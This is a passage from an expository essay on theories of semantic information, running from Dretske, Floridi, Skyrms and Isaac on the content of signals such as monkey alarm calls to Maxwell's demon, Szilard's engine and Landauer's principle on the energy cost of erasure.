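The philosopher D. M. Kraemer kept more of Dretske's approach and changed what the signal is about. Dretske had allowed that an uncertain signal could carry the information that something is *probably* so, but Kraemer argues that Dretske's definition doesn't support this. For an alarm call to carry the information that there is a 67% chance of an eagle, it would have to be certain, given the call, that the chance is 67%, and less than certain without the call. That requires objective probabilities about probabilities, which Kraemer finds implausible.

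Kraemer proposes instead that only sequences of signs carry such information. If an eagle is present for about two-thirds of a long run of calls, the run carries the information that roughly two calls in three are true. This could explain how monkeys learn how far to trust one another, but a monkey deciding whether to look up is responding to only one new call.

The accounts therefore differ over both true and false alarms.

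| Account | One call with an eagle overhead | One false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No information that an eagle is near | None |
| Scarantino | 2.74 bits about an eagle | 2.74 bits about an eagle |
| Cohen and Meskin | Information about the eagle, if the monkey would otherwise have been silent | None about an eagle |
| Millikan (2000, 2004) | Information about the eagle, if the connection is the usual one | None about an eagle |
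| Kraemer | No probabilistic information, which only a series of calls carries | None |

### What a chain loses

If a signal only has to raise a probability, information no longer has to obey the xerox principle. In the running example, the monkey misses ten eagles in 1,000 occasions. Suppose these ten all belong to a dark species that it can't see against the trees. A call raises the probability of an eagle from 0.1 to 0.67, and the presence of an eagle raises the probability of a dark eagle from 0.01 to 0.1. Yet a call lowers the probability of a dark eagle from 0.01 to 0, because the monkey never calls when one is there.

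The chain can fail even when its second link is certain. If there is an eagle, the statement "there is an eagle or the monkey is silent" must be true. A call makes an eagle more likely, but it lowers the probability of that statement from 0.955 to 0.67. Dretske's nested information therefore has no counterpart for signals that only raise probabilities, because a signal can carry positive information about an eagle and negative information about something that every eagle guarantees.

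Probability-raising does pass along a chain if C is connected with A only through B. In that case,

p(A|C) − p(A|not C) = [p(B|C) − p(B|not C)] × [p(A|B) − p(A|not B)]

If both factors on the right are positive, their product is also positive, but it is smaller than either of them unless one link is perfect. Suppose a second monkey can't see the sky and responds only to the first, calling with a probability of 0.9 after a call and 0.05 after silence. A third monkey responds to the second in the same way. The probability of an eagle is 0.67 after the first monkey's call, 0.49 after the second's and 0.39 after the third's. Suppes would have expected this loss, and even the third call raises the probability well above its starting value of 0.1. But if we know only that each link carries positive information, we can't tell how much the whole chain carries, or whether it carries any.

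### Whether information must be true

Dretske denied that information can be false, which may seem at odds with the idea that a false alarm can carry information about an eagle. He compared false information to decoy ducks, which are not ducks. *From Data to Semantic Information* (Floridi, 2003) defends a similar view of the contents of sentences, databases and encyclopaedias. Many writers in information science define information as well-formed, meaningful data. Floridi adds that the data must also be true, and regards misinformation as pseudo-information.

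In *Information Without Truth*, Scarantino and Piccinini (2010) answer two of Floridi's arguments, one of which concerns adjectives. A male policeman is male and a policeman, but a good policeman may not be a good person. Floridi thinks that "false information", like "good policeman", can't be split into two separate descriptions, because the claim that the earth has two moons isn't information about the earth that also happens to be false. Scarantino and Piccinini seem right to reply that this assumes what Floridi set out to prove. Anyone who accepts that information can be false will say that the claim is both false and information, just as false testimony is both false and testimony.

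In his other argument, Floridi imagines a chemistry manuscript in which somebody has negated every true sentence, so that "water is H₂O" becomes "water is not H₂O". The manuscript has surely lost information, but if falsehoods count as information, it seems to contain as much as before. Scarantino and Piccinini answer that a book can lose particular information without containing less in total. If somebody replaced every truth about chemistry with an equally informative truth about biology, the book would lose its information about chemistry, even though every sentence would still be true.

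They also appeal to scientific usage. Psychologists have reported that older adults are more likely than younger ones to believe false information, and computer scientists say that computers process information whether or not the data are true. Fresco and Michael, in *Information and veridicality*, similarly argue that the truth requirement is mistaken if information is supposed to explain human cognition. This usage counts against Floridi's proposal to make truth a condition on every notion of semantic information, but it can't settle what information must be, and a theory of knowledge may still need a notion that excludes falsehood.

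Scarantino and Piccinini are closer to Dretske on natural signals than they appear. They agree that a ringing doorbell carries the information *that* a visitor is at the door only if there is one. But they hold that it can carry information *about* a visitor even when nobody is there, because the ring still makes a visitor more likely. A false alarm call therefore carries no falsehood. It misrepresents only if it also has the content that an eagle is near, which a change in probability doesn't give it.

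Millikan would still object that nothing can be a sign of something that isn't there. Scarantino tests this with made-up figures for a patient who starts with a 10% chance of each of three illnesses. A fever raises the probability of measles to 99%, raises that of flu only to 10.01%, and lowers that of dengue to 0.01%. On Scarantino's reading of Millikan's later theory, the fever is a sign of an illness if the pattern connecting them is non-accidental and the patient actually has the illness. So if the patient has dengue, the fever is a sign of dengue, even though it makes dengue a thousand times less likely.

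Requiring the fever to raise the probability of a disease would exclude dengue. But if the patient has flu, the fever would still be a sign of flu and not of measles, even though any doctor would infer measles. Millikan could say that she is describing what caused this particular fever, while Scarantino is describing what somebody could reasonably conclude from it. Both are useful to know, but only the second can explain why the doctor treats the patient for measles.

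### Knowledge without certainty

None of the weaker conditions can simply replace Dretske's in his definition of knowledge. In Penfield's example of the test for the Huntington's gene, a positive result makes it far more probable that a person with no family history has the gene, but still very unlikely. If such a person does have the gene and believes so because of the test, positive information has caused a true belief, but the person hardly knows that they have the gene. Scarantino accepts that his theory can't reduce knowledge to information. He thinks no single theory can both do this and describe the information scientists use to explain behaviour.

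An alternative is to require that the belief come from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Stegmann notes that probability-raising doesn't ensure this either. If a signal raises the probability of a predator from 5% to 45%, an animal that infers a predator every time will be wrong more often than right. The signal gives the animal some reason to expect a predator, but not enough for knowledge. Millikan's condition on coincidence is no stricter in the cases that matter most, since a correlation can influence how animals behave even when most alarms are false.

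The counterfactual theory implies too much knowledge when the condition being detected is rare, although it looked more promising for knowledge because it handled the witness and the newspaper so well. The test gives only 2% false positives, so a carrier who tested positive would almost certainly have tested negative without the gene. According to the theory, the positive result therefore carries the information that they have the gene, and believing it would give them knowledge. Yet more than 99% of positive results among people with no family history are false. The theory gives this result because the counterfactual depends on the test's false positive rate, not on how rare the gene is.

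Defenders could insist that a 2% error rate is too high for us to say that the test *would* have been negative. But any error rate above zero causes the same problem if the condition is rare enough. To exclude every such case, they would have to require that the signal never occur without the condition, which amounts to Dretske's demand for certainty.

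## From amounts of information to content

An alarm call does not have the content that an eagle is near just because it raises the probability that one is. Whether probability theory can supply what is missing depends on what content is. Well before Dretske wrote, logicians had proposed that the content of a sentence is the set of possibilities it excludes.

### What a sentence rules out

Rudolf Carnap and the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel built a theory of information on this idea in 1952. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) illustrates it with a waiter who brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two. The waiter asks who ordered the soda. The answer leaves only one possibility, so the waiter needn't ask about the espresso.

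Bar-Hillel and Carnap used simple artificial languages with a finite number of possibilities. Suppose a language has only two atomic sentences, "there is an eagle" (E) and "there is a leopard" (L). There are then four possible worlds, which contain both animals, only the eagle, only the leopard, or neither. If we treat them as equally probable, the probability p(s) of a sentence s is the share of worlds in which it is true. Bar-Hillel and Carnap measured the amount of information in s in two ways:

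cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = −log₂ p(s)

| Sentence | Worlds it excludes | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| E or not E | none | 0 | 0 bits |
| E or L | 1 | 0.25 | 0.42 bits |
| E | 2 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| E and L | 3 | 0.75 | 2 bits |
| E and not E | all 4 | 1 | infinite |

The formula for inf is the same as for surprisal, but here p(s) is the probability that the sentence is true, not that a source will produce it.

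They needed two measures because neither adds up in every case where we would expect it to. E and L are independent, and inf correctly gives 1 + 1 = 2 bits for both together. Their cont values add up to 1, but "E and L" has a cont of only 0.75, because both sentences exclude the world with neither animal and the sum counts that world twice. By contrast, "E or L" and "E or not L" exclude one world each, and together they are equivalent to E. For these, cont correctly gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, but inf gives 0.83 bits instead of 1.

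The set of excluded worlds is more informative than either number. E and L score the same on both measures but exclude different worlds, so the theory distinguishes a sentence's content from its amount of information. It also makes logical relations easy to describe, since one sentence entails another exactly when it excludes every world that the other excludes. However, the theory applies only to sentences that already have meanings. We have to know in which worlds E is true before we can calculate anything, so the theory doesn't explain how a monkey's call could come to mean what E means.

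### Contradictions, tautologies and distance from the truth

The last row of the table contains the theory's best-known oddity. A contradiction is false in every world, so it has the greatest possible content and infinite information. Bar-Hillel and Carnap accepted this, saying that they were not concerned with whether information is true and that a contradiction asserts so much that "it is too informative to be true" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

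An infinite surprisal causes no problem in Shannon's theory, because a message with a probability of 0 never arrives. But people do contradict themselves, and a listener who hears "there is an eagle and there is no eagle" doesn't learn whether there is an eagle. The infinite value makes sense as a measure of how much the speaker has claimed, but not of how much a listener can learn. Each further claim excludes more possible worlds, and a contradiction excludes them all, including the actual one.

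A logical truth excludes no possibilities and so contains no information. But we can turn any valid argument into a logical truth of the form "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". Nobody would then ever learn anything from a mathematical proof, a consequence philosophers call the scandal of deduction. Bar-Hillel and Carnap replied that "information" has other senses, such as a psychological one, in which a theorem may contain a great deal for a particular person. Jaakko Hintikka later extended their theory to a much richer logical language and found a measure on which some deductions yield information. On this measure, many deductions in that language still yield none, and neither does any deduction in the simpler language that Bar-Hillel and Carnap used.

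Floridi, who holds that information must be true, proposed a remedy for contradictions in 2004. He replaced a sentence's probability with its distance Θ from the situation it is supposed to describe. The distance is 0 for a completely accurate description. It grows towards 1 as a true statement becomes vaguer and fits more situations, and it reaches 1 for a tautology. On the false side it runs from 0 to −1, which is the value for a contradiction. The degree of informativeness is then

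ι = 1 − Θ²

A true statement halfway between precision and vacuity scores 0.75, and tautologies and contradictions both score 0.

This gives the right result for contradictions, but it has drawbacks. Bar-Hillel and Carnap could calculate the information in a sentence from the language alone, whereas Floridi needs to know the facts. Also, false statements no longer count as information, however useful they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example of a caterer preparing for an event that exactly 200 people will attend. "There will be 201 people" is false and "there will be between 100 and 200" is true, but the caterer would do better with the false estimate. Floridi can say that the false estimate is informative without being information. Others, including D'Alfonso, measure information by closeness to the whole truth, so a false statement that is nearly right can carry more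 information than a vague true one.

Floridi's remedy does not help with deduction, because it still assigns zero information to logical truths. It also does not explain where content comes from. In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?* (2005), Floridi requires only that data already have a meaning. He sets aside how they get it, which he considers one of the hardest questions in semantics.

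### The whole list of changes

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in his book *Signals* (2010) that Shannon's theory already provides contents, even for signals that belong to no language. Isaac (2017), in *The Semantics Latent in Shannon Information*, develops the same idea. The content of a signal *r*, on this view, is the list of its pointwise mutual information with every state of the world:

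⟨ log₂ [p(s₁|r) / p(s₁)], log₂ [p(s₂|r) / p(s₂)], … ⟩

If the eagle comes first in the list, the content of the alarm call is ⟨+2.74, −1.43⟩ and the content of silence is ⟨−3.11, +0.14⟩. Dretske complained that averages lose the content of particular signals. Skyrms and Isaac keep the numbers that go into Shannon's average separate. Their lists therefore distinguish the troop that calls for eagles from the troop that calls when the sky is clear, although both channels carry 0.27 bits.

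Isaac points out that Alan Turing and his colleagues at Bletchley Park had developed much of the same mathematics independently of Shannon. They wanted to work out the settings of the German Enigma machine from intercepted messages, so they needed to know how strongly each piece of text supported each possible setting, and for Isaac this support is already a kind of meaning.

The list view addresses both reasons for doubting that pointwise mutual information amounts to content. One was that a signal makes many things more likely at once, and Skyrms and Isaac include them all in the list. In Isaac's example, the list for smoke has large positive values for fire, danger and poor visibility, and a negative value for a thunderstorm. The values also depend on the surroundings, so smoke would not mean fire in a world where something is always burning and smoke is rare.

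The other reason was symmetry, since the number is the same from call to eagle as from eagle to call. Isaac replies that the content of the call is a set of changes in probability, not an eagle, and that these changes don't mean the call. That is true, but the eagle still has its own list of changes, including +2.74 for the call. Isaac accepts that every event has a content in this sense. Which events a creature treats as signs depends on what it can perceive and what matters to it. Somebody who sees flames through the window of a fire door may take them as a sign of smoke and cover their face before opening the door.

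Lists are less like the contents of sentences when we combine them. For Bar-Hillel and Carnap, "s and t" excludes everything that s or t excludes. Lists have no such rule, because the probability of an eagle given two signals doesn't follow from its probability given each of them. Negating a signal doesn't just reverse the signs in its list either. If a die shows a two, the number is certainly even, so the entry for "even" is +1 bit, but if we learn only that it isn't a two, the entry is −0.32 bits. Similarly, the list for silence is not the list for the call with the signs reversed. Isaac thinks it would be chauvinistic to demand that every theory of meaning work like logic. Natural signs probably don't need rules of combination, but a theory without any can't fully explain what sentences mean.

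### Evidence from word counts

Isaac supports the view with experiments by John Bullinaria and Joseph Levy, who tried to extract the meanings of words from a large body of text. They counted how often each word occurred near every other word and turned the counts into lists of numbers in various ways. They tested whether words with similar lists had similar meanings, using tasks such as sorting words into categories and answering synonym questions from an English test for foreign learners. For example, the list for "hypothesize" should be more similar to the list for "posit" than to the list for "subjugate".

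The best lists contained pointwise mutual information with every negative value set to zero. Lists that kept the negative values, as Isaac's theory recommends, did worst. He attributes this to small samples. Two words may by chance never occur together in a text, which produces a huge negative value that means nothing. When Bullinaria and Levy used even less text, all the methods did worse, but the lead of the lists without negative values grew, which fits his explanation.

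Even so, the successful lists leave out all the evidence *against* anything. Without it, the content of the alarm call would be ⟨+2.74, 0⟩. The experiments better support a narrower claim, that changes in probability matter more than the resulting probabilities, because lists of the resulting probabilities did less well however the researchers compared them. The experiments also count somewhat against one of Skyrms's arguments. He had defended his lists by pointing out that their weighted average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another (1.35 bits for the alarm call). But comparing words by this divergence gave only modest results.

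The lists also describe how words relate to other words, not to things. A list could show that two words for birds of prey are near-synonyms without connecting either word to a bird. Isaac grants this, and Bullinaria and Levy claimed to have captured only some aspects of meaning.

### Errors when the statistics change

On the list view, as on Scarantino and Piccinini's, the content of a false alarm isn't false, because it is still true that alarm calls raise the probability that an eagle is present. Isaac regards this as an advantage because it fits Grice's view that natural meaning can't be false.

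Isaac does allow for a different kind of error. Shannon assumed that sources are ergodic, which means their probabilities are stable and show up in long-run frequencies. If the probabilities change, a signal's content may no longer match them. Suppose most of the eagles leave, so that an eagle is present only 1% of the time, but the monkeys still make mistakes at the same rates. The correct list for a call is now ⟨+3.94, −0.23⟩, and a call that still has the content ⟨+2.74, −1.43⟩ misrepresents the situation.

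This error is odd because it affects every call. Once the probabilities have changed, even a call given with an eagle overhead would be wrong, whereas before the change even a false alarm was correct. The theory must also explain why the call keeps its old content after the change. The obvious explanation is that the monkeys learned or evolved to respond to the old probabilities, but then the content depends on their history as well as on the statistics. Isaac says that nobody has yet worked out what information would be in a world of changing probabilities.

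Scarantino thinks the lists should also include the probability of each state given the signal, and the departed eagles illustrate why. After the eagles leave, a call supports the presence of an eagle more strongly than before, by 3.94 bits instead of 2.74. But the probability of an eagle given a call falls from 0.67 to 0.15, and a monkey deciding whether to look up needs to know that probability. On Scarantino's account, the content of the original call is +2.74 bits and a probability of 0.67 for an eagle, and −1.43 bits and a probability of 0.33 for no eagle.

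Scarantino also objects that a bare list of numbers doesn't identify the states the numbers concern. Two signals about unrelated matters could have the same list, and so the same content. He admits that Skyrms could easily solve this by naming the states.

In Scarantino's account, the content of a call includes the listener's starting probability, since anyone who knows that the probability is now 0.67 and that the call multiplied it by 6.7 can work out that it was 0.1 before. The same call therefore has different contents for monkeys with different background data. This suits a theory of what a listener can learn, but it fits less well with the idea that the monkeys share a call with a common meaning.

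### Lists that can't be false

We usually expect a content to be true or false on each occasion. Birch, in *Propositional content in signalling systems*, argues that Skyrms's theory can't provide this, though Skyrms thought it could. According to Skyrms, if a signal reduces the probability of some states to zero, making their entries in the list minus infinity, it has the propositional content that one of the remaining states obtains. For example, a signal with the list ⟨1.26, 0.68, −∞, −∞⟩ has the content that the world is in state 1 or state 2. This is close to Bar-Hillel and Carnap's idea of content as what a sentence excludes.

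Birch objects that no signal can ever be false on Skyrms's account, because Skyrms equates the probabilities with actual frequencies. The signal excludes states 3 and 4 only if nobody ever sends it in either state, so sending it falsely would mean it no longer excluded that state. The alarm call has no infinite entries, so on Skyrms's view its content is only that there is an eagle or there isn't, which is no information by Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measures.

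A lower standard would allow error. If reducing a probability below 2% counted as excluding a state, silence would mean that there is no eagle, and this content would be false on the ten occasions in 1,000 when the monkey misses an eagle. Birch rejects this solution because he wants to keep Dretske's principles about chains and conjunctions.

Isaac replies to this sort of objection that contents need only be open to evaluation, and that there is no agreement about what propositions are. His lists are open to evaluation, since they can match or fail to match the actual probabilities. But this evaluates a whole pattern of signalling and doesn't give a truth condition for an individual call.

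### Looking beyond the actual frequencies

Birch proposes that a signal's content depends on the information it would carry in an ideal version of the signalling system. He uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population. A separating equilibrium is a state that evolution would leave unchanged and in which each signal goes with exactly one state of the world. A signal's content is what it would indicate in the separating equilibrium nearest to the population's actual behaviour. For the monkeys, this is presumably the one in which they call if and only if there is an eagle. The call therefore means that there is an eagle, and a third of calls are false.

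Birch prefers this to saying that a signal means what it has the function of indicating, because an animal that deceives another may be functioning properly. On his account, a signal's meaning depends on how a model divides up the world. If the model's states are "eagle" and "no eagle", the call means *eagle*, but if they are "large bird" and "no large bird", it means *large bird*. Birch acknowledges that the relevant states are hard to identify outside simple models.

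Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, agree that a signal's content can differ from the information it carries, but they explain the difference differently. Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of *Photinus* females and eat the males that respond. If the flash meant only what it correlates with, it would mean "a willing mate or a hungry predator", and it would always be true. Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, start from the same puzzle, that a male who learns only that the flash comes from one or the other has not been misled. Skyrms and Barrett solve this by considering only the contexts in which sender and receiver have a common interest. In those contexts the flash comes from a *Photinus* female ready to mate, so that is what it means, and the predator's flash is false.

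They also give a counterexample to Birch's account. Suppose there are three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in states 1 and 2. In state 3, the sender uses signal 3 99% of the time and signal 2 the rest of the time. The nearest separating equilibrium pairs signal 2 with state 2, so on Birch's account signal 2 means state 2, even though the sender never uses it in that state and every use of it so far would be false. Skyrms and Barrett say it means state 3, which is more plausible.

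Skyrms and Barrett's own account has trouble with honest mistakes. The monkeys' false alarms may occur even when caller and listener want the same thing, so restricting the context doesn't remove them. They then say that the content is what the signal would carry at an equilibrium the animals are close to. They don't say how close the animals must be, and they note that in some species most alarm calls are false.

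Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017) think in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* that we need two kinds of content. Informational content is the list of each state's probability given the signal, which for the alarm call is ⟨0.67, 0.33⟩. A signal that changes none of the probabilities has no informational content. Functional content is a list of how much each state helps to keep the signalling going, measured by how much better sender and receiver do in that state than they would without signals. If both monkeys gain only when there is an eagle, the functional content of the call is ⟨1, 0⟩, and a call made when there is no eagle is false. If the call also gave some protection against another predator, the presence of that predator would have a positive value in the list too.

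This seems the clearest treatment of the problem, but it doesn't derive a semantics from Shannon's theory alone. The list ⟨1, 0⟩ comes from costs and benefits, much as in Millikan's theory. Birch also goes beyond the actual probabilities, by appealing to an ideal equilibrium, and Skyrms and Barrett do so by appealing to the animals' interests. In each case, something outside the statistics of calls and eagles makes it possible for a call to be false.

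### Meaning in an observer's model

Another possibility is that a signal's content lies in how it changes the receiver's picture of the world. Crutchfield and Jurgens (2025), in *Agentic Information Theory*, consider agents that observe a random process one measurement at a time, each using a model with internal states. In the best such model, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they justify the same predictions. The meaning of a measurement is the state it selects, and its *degree* of meaning is the negative logarithm of the probability of that state.

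For example, suppose a source produces 0s and 1s at random, except that the 1s always come in runs of even length. To predict the next symbol, an observer only needs to remember whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If it is even, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next. If it is odd, the next symbol must be 1. In the long run, the model is in the "even" state two-thirds of the time.

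| Measurement | Surprisal | State selected | Degree of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 after an even number of 1s | 1 bit | odd | 1.58 bits |
| 1 after an odd number of 1s | 0 bits | even | 0.58 bits |
| 0 after an even number of 1s | 1 bit | even | 0.58 bits |
| 0 after an odd number of 1s | infinite | start again | 0 bits |

The same symbol can therefore have different meanings, depending on what came before. Meaning also differs from surprise. The second 1 of a pair is completely predictable, but it still signals to the observer that the pair is finished. Each toss of a coin is surprising but has no meaning, because the best model of a coin has only one state, so no toss changes what the observer should expect next.

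The last row of the table resembles the problem of contradictions. A 0 after an odd number of 1s is impossible according to the model, so it is infinitely surprising. The observer cannot interpret it and returns to a starting state of complete ignorance, whose degree of meaning is zero. Crutchfield and Jurgens can thus accept an infinite amount of information without treating it as infinite meaning, and unlike Floridi they don't have to require that information be true.

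Their theory also covers observers with the wrong model. Suppose the source alternates between 0 and 1, but the observer's model rules out only two 0s in a row. After seeing a 1, the observer treats the next 0 as a chance event with a surprisal of 1 bit, although it was certain. Like the error that Isaac described, this is a mismatch between two sets of probabilities, not a single false message.

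The states of such a model are expectations about further measurements. A monkey's model might have a state that normally arises when there is an eagle, but under the theory that state's only content is the calls and silences it leads the monkey to expect. Crutchfield and Jurgens also assume that the agent has a model of its environment, without explaining how it got one. They therefore explain what a measurement means to an observer that already represents the world, but not what makes some of the observer's physical states representations. And since their agents never act, a wrong model does them no harm.

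## Physical entropy and the energy cost of information

The observers in Crutchfield and Jurgens's theory can hold any model of the world without using energy. Real observers are physical objects that need energy, and physicists have worked out the minimum energy that some operations on information require. If that minimum depended on what the information was about, physics might supply the content that Shannon's theory leaves out.

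### Entropy, equilibrium and free energy

Hot coffee in a cool room gives off heat until both are at the same temperature. They are then in thermodynamic equilibrium, and nothing changes on a large scale. The room is so much bigger than the cup that it hardly warms up, so it acts as a heat bath, a body that can absorb or release heat while staying at the same temperature. The coffee never heats up again by drawing heat from the room. Conservation of energy would allow this, but it would violate the second law of thermodynamics, under which the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from chance fluctuations. When an amount of heat Q flows into a bath at absolute temperature T, the bath's entropy rises by Q/T.

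Statistical physics explains entropy in terms of molecules. The coffee's temperature and volume leave open an enormous number of arrangements of its molecules. If pᵢ is the probability of arrangement i, the entropy is

S = −k Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This is Shannon's formula in different units, and one bit corresponds to k ln 2. But Shannon's probabilities can concern anything, such as messages or eagles, while the physicist's cover every microscopic detail of a body. If we ask only whether a small copper coin under a cup shows heads, the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The thermodynamic entropy of the coin's atoms is more than 10²³ bits.

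Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can be turned into work at a given temperature:

F = U − TS

Here U is the system's total internal energy. If we squeeze an ideal gas into half its volume and let it return to its original temperature, it has the same internal energy as before but less entropy, and so more free energy. We can use this extra free energy to push a piston. At a constant temperature, the work we can get from a system is on average no more than the drop in its free energy.

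### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny intelligent being, later known as Maxwell's demon, that guards a trapdoor between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber grows hot and the other cold, although the demon does no work on the gas. An engine could then run on the temperature difference. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to an engine containing a single molecule.

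1. A molecule moves about in a box that is in contact with a heat bath.
2. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule in one half.
3. The demon finds out which half the molecule is in. Both are equally likely, so it gains 1 bit.
4. The demon attaches a weight to the partition so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the partition towards the empty end. The molecule loses energy as it pushes, and the bath replaces this energy with heat.
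5. The demon removes the partition when it reaches the end, and the box is as it was at the start.

A gas of one molecule in a volume V has a pressure of kT/V. As the gas expands from half the box to the whole box, it does kT ln 2 of work, which is the most that 1 bit can yield. At 300 kelvin (27°C), this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

*Information Thermodynamics* (2011) stresses that the engine's energy comes from the random motion of the heat bath, and that the demon need not supply any of its own. Knowing where the molecule is only lets the demon attach the weight on the correct side. But the engine still seems to repeatedly turn heat from a single bath entirely into work, which the second law forbids.

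Szilard concluded that entropy must rise somewhere else in the cycle. De Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves (2025) report in *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* that Szilard did not specify where, and that Léon Brillouin later attributed the increase to acquiring the information. Most physicists now attribute it to erasing the information afterwards.

### Landauer's principle

In 1961 Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat. Suppose a memory is equally likely to hold 0 or 1, and a device resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The memory's entropy falls from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, so they must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer's principle applies to every logically irreversible operation, meaning one whose input we can't work out from its output.

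Charles Bennett used the principle to explain why the demon fails. He argued that a measurement need not, in principle, require any work. But after one cycle the demon's memory still holds a record of where the molecule was. To return everything to its starting state, the demon must erase that record, which takes at least the kT ln 2 of work that the engine has just produced. A demon with a large blank memory can delay the erasure, but only until the memory is full.

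Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, describe in full the first laboratory test, which they and their colleagues had published in 2012. Their memory was a silica bead, 2 micrometres across, in water. A laser beam switching between two points 10,000 times a second created two wells where the bead tended to stay. The left well stood for 0 and the right for 1. At first the barrier between them was more than 8 kT high, so the bead would have crossed it only about once in 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the experimenters lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT and moved the cell holding the water so that the flow dragged the bead to the left. Then they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again.

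The slower the erasure, the less heat it released on average. For very slow erasures, the average extrapolated to 0.72 kT, close to Landauer's limit of 0.69 kT. The limit applies only to the average, and some individual runs released less heat than that, while a few absorbed heat, because random motion carried the bead the right way. The force sometimes failed to move the bead to the left, so the experimenters averaged only the successful runs, which is reasonable in the main series because at least 95% succeeded. An imperfect erasure has a lower limit. In one slow series, only about 80% of runs succeeded, so the limit was 0.19 kT, and the average over all runs was 0.26 kT.

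*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer, 2014) describes the earlier test as one of partial erasure. Its own experiment used a trap in which rapid feedback creates the wells. Another experiment checked that the heat comes from erasure and not from handling information as such. According to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), moving charge across a resistor without erasing known information can release much less heat than kT ln 2.

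### Norton's objection and Myrvold's reply

Few physicists doubt Landauer's principle, but philosophers have disputed both its proofs and its usefulness. John Earman and John Norton posed a dilemma for Bennett. If we assume that the second law applies to the demon, we already know the demon must fail, but if we don't assume it, we can't use it to derive Landauer's principle. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett called this the objection of greatest merit. The objection seems correct, but it doesn't refute the principle, and Bennett's account still shows where in the demon's cycle energy must be dissipated.

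Norton (2025), in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, argues that the limit is far below anything a molecular device could achieve. On that scale no process is certain to finish, since random motion can always undo it. The odds that it is in its final state and not back in its initial state depend on how much entropy it creates:

ΔS = k ln (P_final / P_initial)

An erasure that creates k ln 2 of entropy has only two-to-one odds of being complete at any moment. Odds of twenty to one require k ln 20, or about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. Norton also argues that a measurement must create entropy, because the same fluctuations would disrupt the detector.

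Norton's other complaint is that the usual derivation confuses our ignorance with thermodynamic entropy. Suppose the partition is in place and we don't know which half of the box holds the molecule. The usual derivation gives this state as much entropy as a gas that fills the whole box. But then removing the partition would not increase the entropy, so nothing would explain why the gas expands. Norton still derives a minimum of k ln 2 for an erasure that uses the same procedure for both values and leaves no trace of the old value elsewhere. He gets it from the number of physical states the procedure has to bring together, without referring to what anyone knows.

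The two derivations give different results for a memory that holds 0 in nine cases out of ten. The usual one gives an average minimum of 0.33 kT, because the memory has only 0.47 bits of entropy, while Norton's still gives 0.69 kT. One could try to reach the lower figure by slowly moving the partition until the 0 side fills nine-tenths of the box, then removing the partition. Norton objects that this movement expands the gas if the molecule is on the 0 side and compresses it if the molecule is on the 1 side, which would take different equipment, so it isn't a single procedure.

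The main reply to Norton's argument about fluctuations comes from Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, who proves Landauer's principle without ignoring fluctuations or assuming that any process is perfectly reversible. Suppose one procedure takes n distinguishable states to the same final state, and let δᵢ be the average dissipation when it starts from state i. (Dissipation here is the entropy cost that no return process could recover.) Then

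Σ e^(−δᵢ/k) ≤ 1

For two states, the mean of the two dissipations is therefore at least k ln 2. We can reduce one only by increasing the other. If resetting a 0 dissipates 0.1k, resetting a 1 must dissipate at least 2.35k.

Myrvold also argues that devices can approach the limit. If we change the forces on a molecule slowly enough, the average heat comes as close as we like to the ideal value, though the heat in a single run may be very different. Szilard had compared the second law to a casino, where a gambler may sometimes win but no system guarantees a profit. On this view, fluctuations are like the gambler's wins and losses, and don't change the average.

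However, Myrvold's calculation leaves out the machinery that produces the forces, and Norton's fluctuations might mean that this machinery needs a lot of energy to run. *Information-thermodynamics link revisited* (2019) raises a similar objection to the experiments, which measure the heat released by the bead but not the work of controlling the wells. A 15-milliwatt laser beam, the weakest that Bérut and colleagues used, delivers 0.15 joules in ten seconds, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times Landauer's limit. So the principle seems secure as a lower limit on the energy needed for erasure, which is enough for the question of meaning, but it is less clear whether a complete device could ever get close to that limit.

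### Information as a source of work

Szilard's demon always knows which half the molecule is in. Suppose instead that its measurement is right only 90% of the time. It would then be a mistake to push the partition all the way to the end, because whenever the measurement was wrong the demon would have to squeeze the molecule into no space at all. The best policy is to stop when the side where the molecule probably is fills 90% of the box. The average work is then

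kT [0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5)] = 0.37 kT

The two logarithms are the pointwise mutual information of a right and a wrong measurement, in nats instead of bits. The mutual information between the measurement and the molecule is therefore 0.53 bits, and the demon gets 0.53 × kT ln 2 of work.

The general rule, which Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, tested, is

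⟨ΔF − W⟩ ≤ kT · I

W is the work done on the system, ΔF is the free energy it gains, and the angle brackets mean an average. I is the mutual information from the measurement in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats). Without a measurement, I is zero, and the system can't gain more free energy than the work done on it. A measurement allows it to gain up to kT · I more.

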